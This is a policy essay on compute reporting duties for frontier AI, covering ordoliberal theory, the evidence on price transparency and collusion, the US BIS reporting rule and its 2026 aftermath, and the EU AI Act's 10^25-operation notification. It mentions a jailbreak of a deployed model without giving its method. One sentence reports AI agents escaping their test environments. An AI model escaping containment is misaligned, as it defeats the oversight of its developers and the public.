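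Neither the Freiburg School nor Foucault wrote about innovation ecosystems, the networks of firms, laboratories, suppliers, funders and public bodies that depend on one another for technical progress, so applying framework policy to them is an inference, though not a difficult one. The government would let others choose research projects and would itself work on the conditions they all share, such as patent and liability law, the supply of trained people, access to electricity and chips, and merger control. An environmental intervention might impose a cost or an inspection on training runs above a certain size and let developers decide whether the run was still worthwhile.

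Framework policy does not aim at any particular technology, so a government that adopted it could not promise that AI would develop in a chosen direction. It could only make developers bear more of the harm they cause and stop them from shutting out competitors. Environmental intervention offers more control over direction, but it requires the government to predict correctly how companies will respond.

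### An ordoliberal reading of the EU AI Act

Wörsdörfer has applied a revised version of ordoliberalism to the European Union's AI Act. He was writing about the drafts of 2021 to 2023, so not all of his criticisms apply to the law adopted in 2024. He welcomed the Act's binding rules, which set it apart from the many voluntary codes on AI ethics, and its planned public database of high-risk systems. He criticized its governance under seven headings: enforcement, democratic and judicial oversight, procedural rights, protection of workers, institutional clarity, funding and staffing, and sustainability.

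The first issue was enforcement. Under the drafts, a provider would largely decide for itself whether its product counted as AI, whether it was high-risk and how to meet the requirements. Public authorities would check only after the product was on sale. Private standards organisations, in which industry has a strong voice, would work out the technical details. Some outside inspectors would be paid by the companies they inspected, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

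Under the drafts, people harmed by an AI system also had no right to complain to the market surveillance authorities. The drafts involved seven kinds of oversight body, and it was unclear how these related to one another. The Commission expected enforcement to need only one to 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level. Wörsdörfer also cited Eucken's principle that companies should pay for the damage they do to others, and objected that the Act did little about the energy and water that data centres use.

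Wörsdörfer's main remedy was a compulsory independent audit of every high-risk system before it went on sale, backed by a regulator with the power to investigate. He also wanted better-funded agencies. In the companion article, he argued that AI rules should go together with competition policy, because rules on ethics do not reduce the power of very large technology companies.

Not all of this is distinctively ordoliberal. Many human-rights lawyers and campaign groups, whom Wörsdörfer cites, had already made the same points about workers and complaints. Giving regulators more staff and wider powers is also somewhat at odds with a school that distrusts official discretion. His most ordoliberal point is that the state must be independent of the companies it regulates, and this applies directly to compute reports. A developer calculates its own training compute, much as chemical plants estimated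 their own releases. An authority without the staff or legal power to check the figure would depend on the companies it was supposed to supervise.

### Is a compute report a framework rule?

A compute reporting duty fits the ordoliberal model in some respects. It applies to everyone above a threshold, and a company can know in advance whether it will be covered. It does not favour one developer's technology over another's or prescribe what anyone builds. A high threshold also spares small companies the paperwork, which helps keep the market open to newcomers. In all these respects, the duty is closer to *Ordnungspolitik* than are the case-by-case licences that the United States uses for some chip exports to China.

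Compute reporting duties resemble the ordoliberal model less than they first appear to. A rule can be general in form and still apply to only a handful of companies, all of which the legislators could have named. If the authority can easily move the threshold, the rule becomes less predictable. More importantly, a report does not create competition, break up a cartel, open a market or make anyone liable for harm. At most it supplies facts that a government might use for those purposes, such as evidence that one company has bought up most of the available chips.

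An authority can also use the same facts for the kind of intervention that Eucken disliked. If it knows every developer's planned training runs, it could call one developer and suggest a delay, or quietly offer another help with its electricity supply. None of this would require a new law, and if the reports were confidential, outsiders might never find out. A company in regular contact with the authority might even welcome the arrangement, since it could ask for favours in return.

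Whether a reporting duty fits the ordoliberal model depends largely on what the law allows the authority to do with the reports. If the law says in advance that any training run above a certain size requires a particular safety test, for every company, the report helps to enforce a framework rule. If the authority may respond as it thinks best, the report is the first step in process policy. An ordoliberal could accept some discretion in a field that changes this quickly, but would want it narrow and open to challenge in court.

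Publishing the reports instead of keeping them confidential would make secret favours harder, and it seems to suit ordoliberalism, which relies on informed buyers and sellers. Competition authorities have tried making prices public, with mixed results.

### When sellers read the price list

Competitors can read published prices too, which can help them collude. The American economist George Stigler, who appears in Foucault's lecture, explained why in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Companies that agree to keep prices high always have a reason to cheat, because any one of them can win customers with a secret discount. The agreement lasts only if the others can detect the discount. Stigler observed that public tenders, where officials open the sealed bids in public and announce who offered what, are ideal for detecting such discounts.

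A simple textbook model shows why speed matters. Suppose that *n* equal sellers share a total profit of Π each quarter at the high price. One of them secretly undercuts the rest and takes all of Π until the others notice, *k* quarters later. A price war then wipes out everyone's profit for good. Let δ be the value today of one euro of profit next quarter. Staying in the agreement is worth

(Π / n) / (1 − δ)

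and cheating is worth

Π × (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

Staying is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers, the right-hand side is about 0.67. If δ is 0.9 and the others notice cheating within one quarter, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the agreement holds. If they need four quarters, the left-hand side falls to 0.66 and cheating becomes slightly more profitable than keeping to the agreement. With ten sellers, the right-hand side rises to 0.9, so the agreement barely holds even if the others notice after one quarter. Prompt publication therefore helps sellers coordinate the most when there are few of them.

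The model leaves out what publication does for buyers. Buyers who do not know that another seller is cheaper will not switch, and a seller has little reason to cut its price if nobody will hear about it. Publication can make price cuts more rewarding, but it can also make them easier for rivals to see. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to collect and publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Danish competition law at the time relied heavily on transparency, and the authority expected publication to make the market more competitive. Concrete has to reach the building site before it sets, so each plant serves only nearby sites, and buyers have few sellers to choose from. Sellers had list prices but negotiated discounts privately with each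 customer.

Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication, when general inflation in Denmark was about 2%. They concluded that neither a recovery in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. Their preferred explanation was that publication had exposed secret discounts and so weakened competition between sellers. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one small industry, and something unmeasured could have contributed. Still, the increase was large and quick, and the authority had intended publication to lower prices.

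In 2012 Chile began requiring petrol stations to report their prices to a government website where drivers could compare them. The government introduced the requirement region by region, so Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations already covered with stations not yet covered. This makes the design stronger than the Danish one.

Stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost, rose by 9% on average. If the margin made up a tenth of the retail price, drivers would have paid about 0.9% more for petrol. Margins rose most where drivers searched little for cheaper petrol. All stations could use the website to watch their rivals, but it put pressure on them only where enough drivers used it too.

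Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, concluded in a 2011 inquiry that five oil companies together dominated the country's petrol stations. It also found that the companies already monitored one another's prices closely, partly by having station operators check nearby competitors and report back. The government responded by setting up a market transparency unit for fuels inside the Cartel Office, and the unit began work in 2013. Around 14,500 stations must report each change in the price of petrol or diesel within five minutes. The unit passes the data to private apps and websites for drivers, and the Cartel Office can use it to look for illegal conduct.

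Economists disagree about the effect. *The Impact of the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels on Gasoline Prices in Germany* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that prices had gone up. *Price Transparency Against Market Power* (Montag and Winter, 2020) compared individual German stations with French ones and found that retail margins had fallen by about 13%, with a stronger effect where local radio stations broadcast the cheapest prices. The station-level data makes the fall in margins more convincing, but both results depend on the comparison group, and the disagreement between two careful studies is a reason for caution.

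The effect may also have changed over time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations that appeared to have adopted automatic pricing software after it became widely available around 2017. Where only two stations competed, margins rose when both had adopted it but not when only one had. Software that reacts to a rival's price within minutes makes undercutting much less profitable, and it needs a constant supply of price data.

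The most likely explanation for the different results is that different groups learned something new in each case. Danish builders already knew what discounts they had been offered, but the concrete companies did not know what their rivals were offering. German oil companies already knew one another's prices, so drivers had the most to gain. In Chile both sides learned something, and the outcome depended on how many drivers used the information. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the three cases were not a single experiment.

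### Publishing compute capacity, or keeping it confidential

None of these registers covered computing, and a company's stock of chips is not a price. But capacity data can still help companies coordinate. If every cloud provider could see how much its competitors planned to build, each might build a little less, confident that the others would do the same. Universities and small developers would then keep paying high prices to rent chips.

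The market for large amounts of compute looks more like Danish concrete than German petrol. A few suppliers provide most of it, and the biggest customers negotiate privately. Those customers have expert staff and can ask several providers for quotations, so they would learn relatively little from a public register. Suppliers would learn more, especially about discounts and future plans. The danger is smaller than it was in concrete, because large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so suppliers can already see some of what their competitors are doing.

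The risk of coordination also depends on the kind of information published. The total compute behind a model that is already on sale reveals little about next year's rental prices, although it may reveal trade secrets. Current prices, unused capacity and construction plans, broken down by company, are much more useful for coordination. Authorities often try to reduce the risk by publishing only industry totals, but this works badly when there are few companies. If two companies supply a market, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With three, each learns the combined figure for the other two. Delaying publication offers better protection but makes the figures less useful to everyone else.

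This is uncomfortable for people who want reports to support agreements on AI safety, because an agreement among developers to limit their training runs has the same structure as an agreement among concrete companies to keep prices up. Each party is tempted to cheat, and the agreement is more likely to last if the others would find out quickly. A safety agreement therefore needs the same information that an economist would want to keep from rivals. Whether the coordination is welcome depends on its purpose, and a published compute figure could support either a safety agreement or a cartel. Eucken would presumably have objected to letting the companies choose the limit themselves.

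The model also suggests that a safety agreement could be harder to maintain than a cartel. The model assumes that a price war takes away everything a cheat might earn later, but a developer that secretly trained a much more capable AI system might keep its lead long after the others found out. If so, quick detection would deter it less. The parties would need to learn about a training run before it finished, which would require reports on plans and work in progress, the most sensitive information to publish.

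These considerations favour confidential company-level reports, with only older or less detailed figures published. The German arrangement suggests also letting the competition authority see the data, so that officials looking for collusion know at least as much as the companies do. Confidentiality would still leave room for secret favours, which a government could limit by setting out in law what the authority may do with a report and requiring it to publish its reasons whenever a report leads it to intervene.

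## The US duty to report training runs and clusters, 2023 to 2025, and what followed its end

From late January 2024 to January 20, 2025, the United States required confidential reports on frontier compute to the federal government. The Commerce Department carried out one mandatory survey and drafted a permanent rule for quarterly reporting, but the rule never took effect. In 2026, with no reporting duty in place, federal officials intervened in the release of frontier models far more directly than the draft rule would have allowed.

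### The executive order and the first survey

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the models' results in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

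The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Nobody can be sure of this ability before training the model, so the order used compute as a proxy until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order also required Commerce to propose a separate rule on cloud providers with foreign customers.

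Section 4.2(a) drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct parts of industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the President to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that the government had mainly used this section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

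On January 26, 2024, BIS sent its new survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers now had to share vital information, especially safety test results, and report large clusters.

### The quarterly duty that BIS proposed

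In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the single survey with ongoing reports. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) described the January survey as a pilot.

The text in the Federal Register (2024) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs and left biological models to a separate survey. Its definition of a cluster no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, so neighbouring buildings with a fast enough connection could count as one cluster. But it raised the required network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, so a cluster with 200 Gbit/s connections would have met the order's definition but not the new one.

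A company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it planned to cross either threshold in the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

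The questions had to cover training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, the results of red-team tests, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could add further topics. Officials would have learned much more from the answers than from the initial email or the compute figure. The compute threshold mostly determined which companies BIS could question.

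BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had required less computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations. The early reports would therefore mostly have covered models that companies were still planning or training. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting Development* (2024), a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year's imprisonment for those responsible. The threat of prison might have deterred a frontier developer, but the fine was too small to do so.

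BIS said it wanted the information to learn whether models were reliable and secure enough for the defence industry, and whether enemies could use them to develop weapons. It also wanted to know whether the government should stimulate their development or support particular types. Reports could therefore have led to subsidies as well as restrictions. Eucken would have classed support for particular types of model as process policy.

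### How many chips reach the threshold?

The cluster threshold is easiest to understand in terms of the H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision:

10^20 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At about $40,000 each, these would cost roughly $4 billion. In practice, a training run uses only part of the chips' peak speed, a share known as utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and the time it needed to reach the training threshold would be:

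10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The two thresholds were roughly consistent, since a cluster just large enough to be reportable could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A smaller cluster of 20,000 H100s, at the same utilisation, could pass 10^26 operations in about 146 days. The developer would then have had to report the run, even though nobody had to report the cluster.

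The proposal counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how many bits long the numbers had to be. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so about 50,500 of them reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. A company with 60,000 H100s could therefore have honestly calculated its peak as about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, well below the threshold, or about 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, above it.

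The rule referred to a cluster's maximum performance "for AI training", so a company could have argued that only the precision normally used for training should count. But what was normal would have been open to dispute, and could change as training methods did. If 4-bit speed counted, a cluster of newer chips that ran four times as fast at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit could have reached the threshold with a quarter as many chips. BIS settled a similar question by excluding sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and can double a chip's advertised speed.

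The training threshold has less of this problem because a developer counts the operations it performed rather than choosing a theoretical maximum. An 8-bit operation still counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though it handles less information.

BIS already had a measure that largely avoids the ambiguity. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length, so an H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. A threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have corresponded to 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, and one of 800 million to the same speed at 8 bits. With either, the company with 60,000 chips, which total about 950 million TPP, would have known whether it was above the threshold. Both thresholds are far higher than the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 export rule on renting compute.

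### What companies and critics asked for

According to Bullock, no leading AI developer that commented on the proposal objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. This would have legally limited what officials could do with a report, as an ordoliberal would want.

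Trade associations focused on how often companies would have to report. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, proposed reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. If reports were annual but still covered only the next six months, a developer could have planned, trained and released a model between two filings.

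Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, recommended in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that BIS base reports on models' performance instead of compute and adjust the duty for open-source models. Performance is closer to what the government cares about, but developers can measure it only once they have a model to test, so the government would have lost much of the six months' notice. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* accepted compute as an interim threshold that BIS should revise over time, and agreed that compliance would cost little compared with training a large model.

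Others wanted BIS to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (2024), Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called for fuller reports on red-team tests, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips. The channel and the registry would have given BIS information to check against the companies' own figures.

The sharpest criticism concerned the reporting duty's legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in peacetime for purposes without a direct link to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, complaining that peacetime surveys under section 705 of the Act would intrude on the lives of people who owned and worked in American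 businesses.

Bullock replied that the act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, homeland security and energy production. Presidents of both parties had used it for civilian purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Nothing in section 705 rules out a continuing survey. This seems the better reading of the text, but it does not fully answer the critics, who also objected on political grounds that Congress had never debated a permanent reporting system for AI. Bullock himself thought a law written for the purpose would be better.

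The act was also an unreliable foundation because it expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the act was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and that Congress did not extend it until November, and then only to January 30, 2026. A few provisions do not expire, but section 705 is not one of them.

No court had to decide the question, because President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the government later abandoned the BIS proposal. The compute duty rested on an executive order and an unfinished rule, so the president could remove its basis with one signature. Greenhouse gas reporting has proved harder to end, because EPA must go through a formal rulemaking to repeal it.

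### A cheap way to keep options open, or a first step to licensing?

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock made the fullest case for bringing such reports back. They start from the possibility that AI will transform society as the Industrial Revolution did, but within ten years, and from deep uncertainty about what AI systems will be able to do. They expect governments to eventually regulate any technology with major military uses, and they think a competent agency takes years to build. If they are right, a government that waits for clear danger will have to act quickly, with inexperienced staff and poor information. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but start collecting information and hiring experts.

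Reporting suits this strategy because officials learn to handle sensitive information before they need it in an emergency. Winter and Bullock would keep some reports confidential but publish less sensitive material so that outside researchers could help analyse it. They also want a regulator, not the legislature, to decide which models count, because a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. BIS had the authority to update its thresholds in this way.

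They estimate that the BIS rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This leaves out the follow-up questions, which account for most of the work. If five companies had split the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated, each would have spent 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working time. That is still very little for a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips. Leaks, which Sastry and colleagues warned about, could be a bigger problem.

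The main reply is that reporting makes stricter regulation more likely. Lawyers advising companies read the proposal this way from the start. Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted that the rule itself restricted nothing but would collect information that could lead to further regulation. Mayer Brown thought the reports would help BIS see where further licensing controls might be warranted. Bullock, who supported the rule, also called it an important first step in regulating frontier models.

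Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers might use them too early or unwisely. They answer that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information are harder to abuse than powers to forbid. They also think that depriving regulators of information is a poor way to prevent bad regulation. Their answer is weaker when the White House itself intervenes hastily, as critics alleged two months after the essay appeared.

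Reporting can also make later intervention easier by setting a legal precedent. In 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, he probably meant Title I, which contains the act's main powers of compulsion. Biden had used only the information powers in Title VII, but his order still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not apply to AI at all. This gives the critics limited support, because even a mild use of an old power can make a harsher use look less novel.

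### Federal intervention in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies would decide whether the framework covered a model by using classified tests of its ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. Coverage thus depended on a model's measured ability instead of the compute used to train it, and the government would examine models after training instead of asking about training runs in advance.

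The order explicitly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the government was nevertheless building a test of whether a model had become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

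Within two weeks, the administration had used compulsion. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its more restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify cutting off access so broadly.

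On June 12, the administration imposed export controls on both models. The controls restricted only foreign access, but Anthropic had no way to block foreign users, or foreign employees of its customers, in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government, saying the loss of access threatened its survival because its developers were in Canada. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain the legal basis for the controls.

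White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on June 30, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, but reserved the right to reconsider.

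Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to companies and organisations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI agreed but, according to Stratfor, did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Papers from groups with quite different politics now described the system as licensing in all but name, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center's paper notes that the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

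The most recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know all the standards. They will also hire the auditors themselves, which raises the concern Wörsdörfer had about inspectors in the European drafts.

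### Would standing reports have made a difference?

The events of 2026 weaken one version of the argument that reporting leads to licensing. The government adopted something close to licensing after it had abolished its reporting duty, so officials evidently did not need standing reports to do so. Reports might still have made intervention easier or earlier.

The reporting duties would probably not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Its immediate cause was a jailbreak that another company had found, and a quarterly report would have mentioned it only if Anthropic already knew about it. Officials would have learned almost nothing about the jailbreak from the number of operations Anthropic had used to train the model. The BIS process was also slow, giving a company 30 days to answer the first questions, while the export controls were in force for only 18 days.

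The follow-up answers might have been more useful. Red-team results could have shown what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and so how much harm a narrow jailbreak could cause. Officials who had read such results for two years might also have known better than to demand unbreakable safeguards. Winter and Bullock expect this benefit from reporting, and it seems plausible here. But the government had other sources, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. The problem in June may have been that the officials making the decision lacked, or did not use, what other parts of government knew.

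Reports could equally have made intervention easier. BIS, which also administers export controls, would have known about a large training run up to six months ahead. Officials could then have pressed a developer to delay or restrict a model before customers depended on it, which Legion LegalTech might have preferred. Outsiders would also have been much less likely to notice, since few people would have known enough about the model to complain.

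A duty to report serious incidents quickly would have suited the June case better than quarterly reports on compute. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years. After AI agents had escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, where Bullock works, later called for mandatory incident reports, saying that voluntary ones had proved insufficient.

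Much of the evidence is confidential, which makes it hard to go beyond plausible arguments. Section 705 forbids the government from publishing companies' survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how complete the 2024 answers were or whether they changed any decision. They also cannot compare the unpublished 2026 framework with the reporting rule. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details in early November.

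There is also no good evidence on whether the duty changed what developers built. At most 15 companies were above the thresholds, and the quarterly duty never began, so researchers have no series of reports to check for training runs just below 10^26 operations. Internal records could answer some of the other questions. The most useful records would show what Commerce learned from the 2024 survey, who in government read the answers, and what officials knew about Fable 5 when they imposed the controls on June 12.

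## The European duty to notify models trained above 10^25 operations

The European duty is part of a statute, the AI Act of 2024, and has applied since August 2, 2025. The American duty was based on a presidential order and ended when a later president revoked it. The European duty also leads to many more obligations, since a developer that notifies the European Commission of a large model must then test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

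### From a number to a label

The Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the former US threshold. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would perform that many operations in about 58 days.

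The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate the total compute before a large training run begins, since they allocate it in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the total, even after release, because any further training it does counts towards the same model. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. Under the guidelines, it does not need to say where the chips are or when training will end. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases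 its enforcement on them.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would usually do so by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot cite safeguards as an argument, because the Commission thinks a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing. All the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission must hear the developer before rejecting the argument and must give reasons for its decision either way.

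The Commission can also apply the label itself when a developer has failed to notify, or when a model below the threshold has equivalent abilities or impact. In the second case, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Developers of labelled models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware from attack. Open-source developers of these models lose their exemptions from some of the Act's paperwork. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn from the market. A company with annual sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, whereas under the BIS proposal it could have faced a penalty of $10,000. If European developers have become more careful, these duties and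 penalties are at least as likely to be the reason as the notification.

The definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time, but the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations in training, or 46 times the threshold. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 can now fairly argue that the model is far from the frontier, but the Commission has to agree. As the threshold ages, more depends on officials' judgement of individual models. Eucken would have disliked that discretion, although the duty to give reasons makes secret favours harder.

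### Only the developer reports

The duty applies to the "provider", which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company's location makes no difference. It remains the provider even if it uploads the model to an online repository owned by another firm. The chip designer, the server maker and the cloud company that rented out the computing power do not have to notify the Commission. For example, Google must give notice of its own large models but not of those that customers train on its chips.

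The Commission therefore gets the compute figure from the developer, the company with the most to lose by reporting it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, notes that compute providers might be able to verify the figure without seeing a developer's proprietary information. It also discusses protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters, and checking whether different counting methods give similar answers. The notification procedure requires none of these measures. The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself, but testing a finished model would reveal much more about its abilities than about how many operations were used to train it.

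The duty also applies only to models that reach the European market. The Commission counts some internal use as reaching the market, such as when a company relies on a model for processes essential to a service it sells. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. A company that trained a model above the threshold purely for its own experiments could therefore argue that it had nothing to notify.

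### Two ways to count

Developers may choose their own method of estimating training compute, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two common methods. The hardware method starts with the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the chips' utilisation.

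The architecture method starts with the model. For most large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every input, it comes to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

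Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the figures for both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours of H100 time, and its technical paper reports utilisation of 38–43%. At 40%, the hardware method gives

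(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

The hardware result is about 16% higher than the token-based one, perhaps because the chip-hours include work that the token count leaves out. If Meta had not published its utilisation and an outsider had assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, the hardware result would have been 5.5 × 10^25, or 45% higher than the token-based one. All these figures are far above the threshold, so the choice of method would not have changed Meta's obligations.

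The gap can be much larger for small models. The Commission lists an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The architecture method would give the same figure only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak speed or spent some of those hours on other work. The Commission used this list to set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, above which it will usually treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

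The 30% margin matters most near the 10^25 threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. This includes the main training run and later fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data (training data produced by another AI model), unless that data is publicly available. Compute spent on rejected data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

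Developers can leave failed experiments out of the count, along with the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They can also leave out evaluations and red-teaming. Extra safety testing therefore does not bring a model closer to the threshold, whereas it would if developers had to count every operation their chips perform.

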